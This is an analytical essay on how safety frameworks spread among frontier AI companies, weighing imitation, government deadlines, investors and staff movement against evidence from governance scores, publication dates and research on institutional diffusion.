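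We would expect dissent and departures if staff believed in the rules more than management did. But OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework after Mądry's reassignment, and the new version it published in 2025 still had all nine of METR's elements, so something other than the original staff was keeping the document in place.

### Founders who left the framework behind

If people carried frameworks with them, companies founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind staff should have been among the first to adopt one. Anthropic was, but many others weren't. METR's December 2025 list does not include Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence, although former OpenAI leaders founded both. Schulman had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the oldest frameworks, before he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The list also omits Mistral, a French company whose chief executive came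 from DeepMind, even though it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Musk co-founded OpenAI and recruited researchers from both labs to xAI, whose framework has the fewest elements of any frontier lab's.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an even better comparison because he has worked both at a company that published a framework and at one that did not. He started Inflection AI in 2022 and had left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business by the time Inflection signed the Seoul promise. Inflection did not publish a framework, while Microsoft published one with all nine elements. The companies, rather than Suleyman, seem to account for the difference.

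Some of these companies had less need for a policy because they were small and couldn't yet build the models it would cover. Safe Superintelligence had not released any model by the end of 2025, Thinking Machines had not released one near the frontier, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft. If so, a founder's background isn't enough, and a company also needs a reason to write a policy, such as a dangerous model or a legal deadline. Naver and G42 also suggest that such reasons matter, because they adopted frameworks without founders from any of the leading labs.

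### Counting the moves

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

If staff carry rules between labs, these figures suggest that Anthropic should have become more like its rivals, since it was hiring so many of their people. Its move to separate capability thresholds is consistent with that. But the figures cover engineers, who rarely write safety frameworks, and one policy director who changes jobs could influence a lab's rules more than a hundred engineers.

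A proper test would use public career profiles to identify who worked on each framework and where they had worked before. Researchers could then check whether a framework's wording moved closer to that of an author's previous employer after the author arrived. The twelve companies on METR's list form 66 pairs, enough for a simple comparison of staff moves and textual similarity, though the pairs overlap and most of the moves probably involve the same few labs. The comparison would also have to account for shared laws and Frontier Model Forum membership. Hiring and copying would still be hard to separate. They occurred together at the elite bank that Still and Strang studied, and a new employee may simply help a company decide whom to copy.

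## The case that little spreads beyond documents

The labs may not be very alike, in which case there is less for copying, government pressure, investors and shared staff to explain. A skeptic would say that only a type of document has spread. Commitments that would stop a lab from doing something it wanted to do, and bodies with the power to enforce them, have spread much less. If so, the frameworks are a case of decoupling.

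### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has compared the documents in the most detail. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies on METR's list against 65 criteria, adapted from industries with a longer history of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for a decent description with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them.

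The totals were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Low scores don't count against copying, since all twelve companies could have copied the same weak document. The researchers' "peer ceiling" is a better test. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median.

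If the companies copied one another thoroughly, that gap between the median and the ceiling would be small, whether they all copied a single leader or each took the best from the others. The frameworks are public, so a company can read a rival's best commitments and adopt them at its next revision. The method does exaggerate the gap somewhat, because picking the highest of twelve scores 65 times also picks up the scorers' generous judgments. Some commitments may also suit only the company that made them. But these two factors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

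The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20. It is narrowest in deciding how much risk is acceptable, where the figures are 39 and 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the labs have an adoption problem in governance and an innovation problem in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI companies have not adopted them. Nobody has a good way to measure the risk from a frontier model, so companies have little to copy when deciding how much to accept. Mimetic pressure would produce a narrower gap there, since it is strongest under uncertainty, but it could equally be that all twelve companies do badly at a hard task.

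The individual governance scores show how little has traveled:

- **Risk officer:** The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0 percent. Only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25, and its rivals had known about that post since September 2023.
- **Risk committee:** G42 was the only company with a formal committee of managers for AI risk. The median was again 0.
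- **Advisory group:** OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group. No other company scored above 25.
- **Internal audit:** Seven of the twelve scored 0, including OpenAI and Meta.
- **Outside audit:** G42 promised annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

G42's scores call for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. They may also reflect that promising audits is easier for a company whose models are not at the frontier. Companies outside the five frontier labs had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may be under less pressure to carry out what they write.

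The practice of explaining how a company decides whether to develop or release a model did spread, with ten of the twelve companies scoring at least 50 percent on it. Companies have therefore been much more willing to describe how they make this decision than to give someone else the power to challenge it.

These results also show that METR's count of common elements misses large differences between companies. Among the six companies that had all nine elements, SaferAI's total scores range from 18 to 34 percent, and its governance scores range from 12 percent at Google DeepMind to 49 percent at Anthropic. The policies have similar headings but very different commitments, which is roughly what decoupling predicts.

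Google DeepMind probably adapted its testing schedule from Anthropic's, but even that schedule did not last. By the time of SaferAI's study, only Anthropic still based its tests on both computing power and time, so Google DeepMind must have dropped at least part of its schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, which is very close to Google DeepMind's original schedule. If Naver took those figures from Google DeepMind, it kept a commitment that Google DeepMind gave up.

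### Revisions that weakened commitments

Two companies revised their frameworks during a study by Stelling and colleagues, who compared the versions line by line. Both revisions were weaker than the originals in several places.

In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. The final version, published that August, says only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also said xAI would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, while the final version says it "may notify" them. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. A month before publishing the final version, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

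Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0, in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier threshold for automated AI research gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI had already dropped the "dedicated workstream" that its 2023 framework set up to look for kinds of risk nobody had thought of yet. No other company adopted the idea, and by 2025 none of the twelve companies assessed scored above 10 percent for looking for unknown kinds of risk.

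Google DeepMind and xAI used their revisions to remove things, whereas in a race to the top they would have added what Anthropic and OpenAI already had. But two companies are a small sample, and perhaps neither changed what it does in practice. The timing also suggests a legal motive, because California's law was about to take effect and a company can't easily break a promise that it "may" do something. That is an inference, as neither company gave a clear reason. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and it explained why at length.

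### Who can overrule the executives

Board designs differ even more than the frameworks do. The table lists who, on paper, could overrule each lab's executives on safety. It also gives the governance scores from Stelling and colleagues and the governance grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. The institute's governance grade also covers how a company treats whistleblowers.

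| Lab | Who could overrule the executives | SaferAI governance score | Safety Index governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function"; above it, Alphabet's board | 12% | C- |
| Meta | The framework names nobody; Zuckerberg's votes elect the board | 15% | D+ |
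| SpaceXAI | The framework names nobody; Musk controls the parent company | 16% | F |

The same five labs' grades for the quality of their safety frameworks range only from B- to D. The reviewers therefore saw bigger differences in how the labs govern themselves than in the documents they publish, although letter grades are a fairly loose measure.

Anthropic's trust is the most unusual of these bodies. It has five seats. Its members have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic designed the trust to gain power in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, until it could elect most of the directors. The company must also notify the trust of actions that would significantly change the corporation or its business. As a failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement.

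The trust has only indirect power over any particular model. Under the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the trust received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If the trust disagreed, it could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can stop a release itself.

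At the other three labs, outsiders can't identify anyone with either kind of power. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Its reviewers also faulted Meta's framework for giving the board no power over releases, and said xAI's lacked any advisory, audit or oversight body.

### Has anyone copied the trust?

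Governance structures apparently do not spread between frontier AI labs through imitation. Ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0 percent for having an oversight body outside the board of directors. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for a passing reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The study covered only frameworks, so it would have missed a trust that a company described only in its charter. But the Future of Life Institute looked at company structures directly and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it covered, had anything other than an ordinary corporate form in mid-2026.

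OpenAI's foundation is the closest equivalent because it also appoints directors and has a public purpose, but OpenAI's nonprofit board is older than Anthropic. If either company took the basic idea from the other, it was Anthropic, whose founders had worked under that board.

Labs with a controlling owner had little reason to want a trust like Anthropic's, and that trust had shown little success for rivals to imitate. By mid-2024 it had chosen only one of Anthropic's directors, and nobody outside the company could point to a decision it had changed.

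### OpenAI's board crisis

Rivals may also have learned from OpenAI which design to avoid. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had the legal right to do this, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

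Anthropic had publicly described its trust two months before the events at OpenAI, so it did not design the trust in response to them. It did contrast itself with OpenAI afterwards. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had said that what happened at OpenAI could never happen at Anthropic, partly because even the directors the trust elects have duties to stockholders. If Israel was right, the duties that made Anthropic look safer to investors and customers also limit what the trust can do in an emergency.

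Labs founded after the crisis fit the idea that people learned to avoid nonprofit control. Ilya Sutskever was one of the four directors who fired Altman, and Mira Murati ran OpenAI for part of that week. Each later founded a lab, and neither put a nonprofit in charge.

However, nobody had copied OpenAI's design before the crisis either. Anthropic's founders rejected it in 2021 and Musk rejected it in early 2023, when OpenAI's board still looked stable. The crisis may have made investors warier of nonprofit boards, as they reportedly were during OpenAI's restructuring, but it can't be the main reason the design didn't spread.

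### Promises and practice

Scores for documents can't show whether companies do what they have written. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of conduct. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. They searched what each of the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question on which they found enough evidence.

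The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, although both had made the same promises. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of them, including Meta, scored 0. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest totals, each at least 60 percent.

This is evidence of uneven follow-through, but it is weaker than it appears from the numbers. For most of the commitments, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they have good reason not to publish how they protect their weights, since the details could help thieves. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its promises without leaving public evidence. Their scores also cannot show whether the companies would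 have done the same things without the pledge.

Whistleblowing is a clearer example of the gap between policy and practice. The Future of Life Institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Four labs had policies of similar quality, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scoring between 5.4 and 5.7 out of 10 and Meta scoring 4.7. SpaceXAI scored 1.0. But the reviewers judged that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company. The reviewers relied on a small number of reported cases, some of them only allegations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

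xAI provides an odder example. The institute notes that after dropping its benefit-corporation status, the company still claimed it in court when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and did so again in May 2025. The label was evidently still useful after the legal duties behind it had gone.

### Two ways a policy can fail

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of technology companies' responsible-AI teams, whose job is to put such policies into practice. Their colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But product launches came first, so colleagues were unlikely to act on a recommendation that might delay one. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that the ethics staff depended on. Without support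 from senior leaders, they had to rely on persuasion, and they took personal risks when they raised problems.

The interviewees described conditions similar to those facing a lab's safety staff, but the interviews are not direct evidence about safety frameworks. They were mostly about issues like fairness and privacy, and the research began in 2022, before any lab had a framework. The companies involved had at least about 6,000 employees, so they can't have included OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller then. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so those who agreed may not have been typical.

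Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed the wider research and found two kinds of decoupling: policy-practice decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, and means-end decoupling, in which the company carries out the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose.

Means-end decoupling, in which an organization follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose, may be the bigger danger for safety frameworks. The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that it is more common where results are hard to measure, and that public scrutiny makes it harder for an organization to ignore its own policy openly. Both conditions apply to frontier labs. A lab could run every test and write every report on schedule and still have set the wrong thresholds. An auditor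 who checked only whether the lab had followed its procedures wouldn't notice the mistake, and it might not be discovered until a catastrophe happened. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Chemical companies had a similar program decades earlier, and researchers could measure its effects. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first the association did not have outsiders check whether members followed the codes, and it did not punish those that didn't.

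Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform. Companies with poor records could join and benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it required.

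The safety frameworks have some of the same weaknesses, since until 2026 a lab faced no legal penalty for ignoring its own framework. But each lab writes its own, so a careful lab can distinguish itself from a careless one more easily than a chemical company could under a common code. However, factories report their emissions every year, and no equivalent figure exists for the risk from an AI model. A study like King and Lenox's is therefore not yet possible for frontier labs, and an ineffective framework would be harder to detect than an ineffective chemical code.

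### Why the documents may understate what has spread

Labs may do more than they publish. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company had described only outside its framework. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published research on letting testers look for any kind of harmful behavior in a model, but its framework does not commit it to doing this. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered the companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The SaferAI score therefore partly reflects how firmly a company's lawyers let it word its commitments.

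A working safeguard can also spread without any lab committing to it in its framework. If Anthropic is right that other companies built classifiers for biological weapons much like its own, the skeptic's case is too strong. But published text can overstate what labs do, too. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the document in which labs normally report them.

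Commitments that exist only on paper can also gain force later, as Lauren Edelman found in her study of American employment law. This happened in the chemical industry in the 2000s, when its association began requiring members to get outside certification. California has already given AI labs' safety frameworks some legal force.

Employees can help turn a written policy into practice. In Horneber's review, they sometimes acted as "institutional entrepreneurs" who pushed their company to carry out a policy, and the ethics workers in the 2023 interviews were trying to do the same. Their position is stronger when the company has made a specific promise in public. An employee can object that a test is late if the framework commits the lab to testing every three months, but has much weaker grounds if the lab may test as appropriate. The vaguer wording that xAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025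 could therefore weaken their safety staff's position even if neither company changed its practice at the time.

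## Whether copying can be told apart from a common cause

Safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve, though the companies have carried them out unevenly. The companies would have published in much the same order whether they copied Anthropic or responded separately to a common cause, such as pressure from the same governments. Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of how frameworks spread among AI companies, so this section's analysis of the labs' dates is an inference from public records. Researchers in other fields have tried for decades to tell copying from a common cause, with far more data, and they can explain quite precisely why it is hard.

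### The reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) asked when a researcher can tell whether a group's average behavior influences its members. This is hard because the members' behavior also makes up the average. Manski thought the researcher is in a similar position to someone who knows nothing about mirrors, sees a person and a reflection move together, and can't tell which is causing the other to move.

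A draft of the article (Manski 1991) used the example of high school dropouts. Students may drop out because their classmates do, which is imitation. They may also be responding to what their classmates are like, such as how poor their families are, whether or not those classmates drop out. Or the school may be bad, which affects each student separately. Dropouts would cluster in the same schools in all three cases.

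Measuring the cluster better doesn't help distinguish copying from a common cause, because both can produce the same average. If each lab has its own reasons to be cautious, worth some number of points, and adds a fraction *b* of the group's average caution, the group's average settles at the average value of the labs' own reasons divided by (1 − *b*). An average of 10 could mean that the labs' own reasons are worth 10 points and they don't imitate each other, or that their reasons are worth 5 points and each lab adds half of the group's average. A researcher who sees only the 10 can't tell which is true without separate information about the labs' own reasons, which might come from an event that affected some labs and not others.

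Manski also proved that researchers can't infer from behavior alone whom people compare themselves with. This is a serious problem for studying AI labs. At the start of February 2025, just before Meta published its framework, five of the other nineteen companies that eventually made the Seoul promise had one (26 percent), as did three of the other four frontier labs (75 percent). Whether Meta was joining a minority or catching up with a majority depends on which companies it was watching, and we can't tell that from the dates.

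### Similar people choose each other

Friends tend to be alike before they meet, which creates a related problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend's example inspired you. Or you might both have a taste for danger, which led you to become friends through a shared love of roller coasters and also leads you both to jump off bridges. Or the bridge might be collapsing, and jumping might be safer than staying.

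Suppose one lab were prevented from adopting a governance structure. A second lab would then be less likely to adopt it if it were imitating the first, but just as likely if both were responding to a common cause. Researchers can rarely run that experiment, so they have to rely on which labs adopted the structure and when.

Shalizi and Thomas showed that this isn't enough if the shared trait is hidden. Your friend's jump is a sign that your friend likes danger. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also a sign that you do, which makes you more likely to jump later. Your friend's jump therefore predicts yours even if you never saw it. Similarly, Anthropic's policy in September 2023 was a sign that its leaders feared catastrophic misuse. Some of them had recently worked at OpenAI, where colleagues probably had similar fears. Anthropic's policy would then have predicted OpenAI's even if nobody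 at OpenAI had read it.

Asymmetry between two parties can suggest that one influenced the other, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose A names B as a friend, B doesn't name A, and A's behavior follows B's more than the reverse. This pattern has been proposed as evidence that B influenced A, but Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the people whom others name differ systematically from the people who name them. So the fact that later labs cite Anthropic's policy more than Anthropic cites theirs isn't conclusive evidence of copying. Anthropic may tend to act early on worries that the other labs share.

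Measuring the hidden trait would make it possible to tell copying from a common cause, but this is expensive and rarely complete, as *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out for social networks. For a lab, it would require knowing how worried its leaders were, and when.

### Cities with and without a mandate

The best studies of diffusion look for cases in which a common cause affected some organizations but not others. In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of how 167 American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935, which required them to hire staff on merit instead of handing out jobs as political favors. A few states required their cities to adopt the rules, while most let cities decide.

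Where the state required civil service reform, cities adopted it quickly. Other cities adopted it slowly. Among these, traits such as a large immigrant population predicted which cities adopted it early, but not which adopted it late. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities wanted to solve their own problems, and that later ones adopted the rules because a proper city was by then expected to have them.

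The comparison of states is convincing because cities didn't choose their state's law. The conclusion that late adopters were copying is weaker, because an unmeasured trait could explain their adoption even though the few measured traits didn't predict it. Anzia and Trounstine argue in *Civil Service Adoption in America* that researchers had largely overlooked one possible factor, city employees, who stood to gain new protections from the reform. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual*, an analysis of 252 cities from 1900 to 1940, found that state rules and city traits together largely determined when and where cities made the change. Researchers still disagree about the causes of this reform, even with hundreds of cases and decades of records.

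### Two takeover defenses

In 1997, Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve compared two practices that both spread among Fortune 500 companies during the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s. A poison pill makes a company much more expensive for a hostile buyer, usually by letting the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

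Poison pills and golden parachutes were both responses to the threat of hostile takeovers. If that threat alone had caused companies to adopt them, they should have spread in much the same way. Instead, poison pills spread quickly between companies that shared a director, and golden parachutes spread slowly between companies with headquarters in the same metropolitan area. *Agents Without Principles* (Davis, 1991) had already traced the pill's spread from July 1984 to August 1989 to shared directors, as well as to ownership and other traits of each company.

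Shalizi and Thomas's objection still partly applies, since companies that share directors may be alike in other ways. But a hidden similarity could account for the results only if it mattered for poison pills and not for golden parachutes, so the study is much stronger evidence of influence than a list of dates would be.

Davis and Greve's result may not hold for companies today. Chu and Davis (2016) found that shared directors could no longer explain how practices spread through American companies. American antitrust law also generally prevents competitors from sharing directors, so frontier labs would need another channel, such as the Frontier Model Forum. A comparison like Davis and Greve's would also need a second structure that had spread among the labs. Anthropic's trust doesn't qualify because no other lab has adopted it.

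### How strong the pressures usually are

In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how articles in six leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They argued that coercive or normative pressure could often have produced the results that researchers had attributed to imitation. A typical study counted how many similar organizations had already adopted a practice and used that count to measure the pressure to imitate. But the count also rises when a regulator makes organizations adopt the practice one after another.

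*Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009) combined the results of many such studies and concluded that social structure has a weak influence on organizations. An earlier draft, *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007), gives more of the numbers, though the published ones may differ. The draft covers 234 results from 51 studies. On average, how similar organizations became had a correlation of 0.07 with coercive pressure, 0.09 with mimetic pressure and 0.10 with normative pressure. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation.

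The three figures are too close together to rank the pressures with any confidence. They are also averages, and a pressure that is usually weak can be strong in a particular industry. Heugens and Lander found weaker effects among private organizations than public ones, and weaker effects in the United States than elsewhere. Most frontier labs are American companies, which is a reason to expect weaker effects from all three pressures. The draft also reports that single-snapshot studies found larger effects than studies that followed organizations over time, so judging the labs by how similar their frameworks look today may overstate the effects of these pressures.

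### When the twelve companies published

Nine companies published their first frameworks after the Seoul summit of May 2024, not twelve as people often write, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, four days before the companies made their promise at the summit. The table gives each company's first framework and how many other companies had already published one.

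| Company | First framework | Frameworks already public | After the Seoul promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | No |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 1 | No |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2 | No |
| Magic | July 2024 | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |
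| Microsoft | February 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft); August 2025 (final) | 5 or more | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | 5 or more | Yes |

The deadline was the Paris summit of February 10 and 11, 2025. Of the companies on METR's list, three published their first framework before the Seoul promise, two between the promise and January 2025, seven within 30 days of the deadline, and none later. These counts include xAI's draft and assume that NVIDIA's document, whose exact date is less certain, also came out around the summit. If only final versions count, xAI published more than 30 days after the deadline.

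The 60 days around the summit are about a tenth of the time between the Seoul promise and the end of 2025. If the nine later companies had published at random times in that period, about one would have published within those 60 days. Google DeepMind also seems to have had the summit in mind, since it released the second version of its framework on February 4.

The five explanations predict different things for the four periods. These predictions are again inferences.

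| Explanation | Before the promise | Promise to January 2025 | Around the deadline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Close rivals follow the first mover | A growing stream of adopters | No special peak | Fastest adoption, since most peers now have a framework |
| Government pressure | Few adopters | Few, since there is still time | A peak | Little until the next deadline |
| Investor pressure | Labs that are raising money | Adoption follows funding rounds | No peak, unless investors set the same date | Adoption follows funding rounds |
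| Movement of people | Labs with staff from the same circle | Adoption follows hiring | No special peak | Adoption follows hiring |
| Resemblance on paper | Fuller documents | Thinner documents | The thinnest documents, just in time | Little revision or enforcement |

Government pressure best explains when the later companies published. Investor pressure is the weakest explanation, partly because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all published around the deadline and were profitable enough not to need a funding round. Copying and shared staff both fit the first three companies well, but neither would produce a peak in February 2025.

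The prediction about thin documents gets mixed support. By METR's count in December 2025, the first three companies' frameworks had all nine common elements, the next two companies' averaged six, and the seven deadline companies' averaged about seven. Later adopters therefore had less complete frameworks than the first three, but the companies that waited for the deadline did no worse than the two that published before it. With only two companies in the middle group, that second result could easily be chance.

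The order of publication within February 2025 is very weak evidence of who copied whom. Companies can't write and approve a safety framework in a few days, so those that published that month could hardly have copied each other's finished documents, though they could all have copied the five frameworks that were already public.

### A simple model of adoption

It is tempting to conclude that governments caused the later frameworks and imitation didn't. A small model shows why the dates can't prove this. Take the twenty companies that eventually made the Seoul promise, and suppose that the chance of a company without a framework publishing one in a given month is:

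*chance = a + bS + gM + cX*

*S* is the percentage of the other nineteen companies that already have a framework, so *b* measures copying. *M* is 1 if governments have obtained a promise to publish and 0 otherwise, so *g* measures the effect of the mandate, a term used loosely here because there was no penalty. *X* stands for the company's own traits, such as how close its models are to being dangerous, and *c* measures how much those traits matter. *a* is the chance when the other terms are zero.

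From October 2023 to May 2024, two of the nineteen companies other than Anthropic published a framework. That is about 1.4 percent of the remaining companies each month. From June 2024 to February 2025 nine more did, or about 6.4 percent a month. The monthly chance therefore rose by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile the average value of *S* rose from about 8 percent to about 23 percent, and *M* went from 0 to 1. If we ignore the companies' own traits for now, this gives:

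*5 = 15b + g*

With one equation and two unknowns, the data fit each of these three cases equally well. If the mandate had no effect, *b* is one-third and copying explains the whole increase. If nobody copied, *g* is 5 and the mandate explains all of it. If *b* is one-sixth and *g* is 2.5, copying and the mandate each explain half.

More companies with the same history would not help us separate copying from the effect of the promise. In the table of dates, every company that published before the promise had at most two frameworks to look at, and every company that published after it had at least three. We would need companies that had made a promise when there were no frameworks to copy, or companies that could see many frameworks but had made no promise. Tolbert and Zucker could compare cities with and without a mandate in the same years, but all twelve AI companies eventually made the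 same promise.

Looking at single months helps a little. From September 2024 to January 2025, five frameworks were public and the promise was in force, but no company published another until February, when seven did. Neither *S* nor *M* had changed at the start of that month, so the deadline must have determined the timing. But these companies might not have published without the earlier examples. A company may also have been willing to keep its promise only because it expected its rivals to keep theirs, in which case it was responding to peers who hadn't published yet. That would make Manski's problem worse, because nobody can observe what each company expected the others to do.

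The months after the summit provide only weak evidence against copying. By March 2025 most of the twenty companies had a framework, so the pull to copy should have been at its strongest, yet by METR's count none of the remaining eight had published one by December. If companies mainly copy what most of their peers do, at least one or two should have followed. But the companies most willing to publish had already done so. The rest included Inflection, which had lost most of its staff, and three Chinese companies under different political pressures, so even a strong pull to copy might not have moved them.

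Companies also chose whether to make the Seoul promise. A city in New York had to follow New York's law, but an AI company that never meant to write a framework could have stayed away from Seoul. Even *g* would therefore mix the effect of the promise with the companies' existing willingness to write a framework. Magic, which joined after the original sixteen, published only two months after the summit, so it may have been acting for its own reasons.

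The promise may also have involved copying. If governments got the idea of thresholds from Anthropic and passed it on to Meta, the mandate was a way for imitation to spread as well as an alternative explanation for why both labs have thresholds.

### AI policies at 52 news organizations

A larger sample of documents doesn't necessarily help to tell copying apart from a common cause. In *Policies in Parallel*, Becker, Simon and Crum compared 52 sets of AI guidelines from news organizations in twelve countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. The guidelines had converged on points such as being transparent about AI-generated content and having humans supervise it. Becker and colleagues argued that institutional isomorphism was the likely explanation, as publishers faced great uncertainty after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that national and organizational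 differences still mattered.

Like the labs, the newsrooms had to write rules for a technology that nobody fully understood, and they could read one another's documents. Unlike the labs, they had no equivalent of the Paris deadline, which makes their convergence a little more suggestive of copying or shared professional norms. But ChatGPT reached all of them at once, and journalists already believed in accuracy and in editors taking responsibility for what they publish, so two editors who had never seen each other's guidelines might well both have decided that a human should check what a chatbot writes.

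Becker and colleagues' word "likely" is therefore about as strong as the evidence allows. Their study has more than four times as many documents as METR's list, but it has the same weakness, because a common shock can also produce similar texts. Its most useful feature for further research is that it covers twelve countries. If publishers resembled others in their own country more than similar publishers abroad, national law or professional bodies would be a better explanation than imitation of famous newspapers. A similar comparison of AI companies would cover very few countries, because most of the twelve companies on METR's list are American.

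### Evidence that would settle it

Manski listed three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments, people's statements about why they acted, and records of what they did. An experiment isn't possible here, because nobody can show Anthropic's policy to a random set of labs and hide it from the rest. The labs' public statements are useful, but companies choose them with an audience in mind. Better evidence would have to come from documents that companies didn't write for the public, or from cases where only one of the possible causes was present.

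Internal drafts would be the most direct evidence. An August 2023 memo proposing a framework at OpenAI would show that the company didn't get the idea from Anthropic's announcement. If staff had instead asked for "our version" of Anthropic's policy in a memo that October, that would show imitation. Such documents sometimes become public. Musk's dispute with OpenAI, for example, has brought out emails from 2017.

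Researchers could start comparing texts now, because companies keep publishing new versions. Google DeepMind alone has released four, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Researchers would test whether each new version moves closer to a rival's wording after that rival publishes something new. They would have to exclude passages that follow METR's templates, the European code or California's law, and concentrate on choices that no outside body had suggested. They should also check whether the new version moves just as close to documents that the rival published later. If it does, the two companies were probably moving in the same direction anyway.

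Checking these changes in wording against staff records would help with Shalizi and Thomas's problem. If two labs have exchanged no relevant staff, shared employees can't be the reason their frameworks grew more alike. The check works only if the records show who wrote each policy, and companies rarely publish that.

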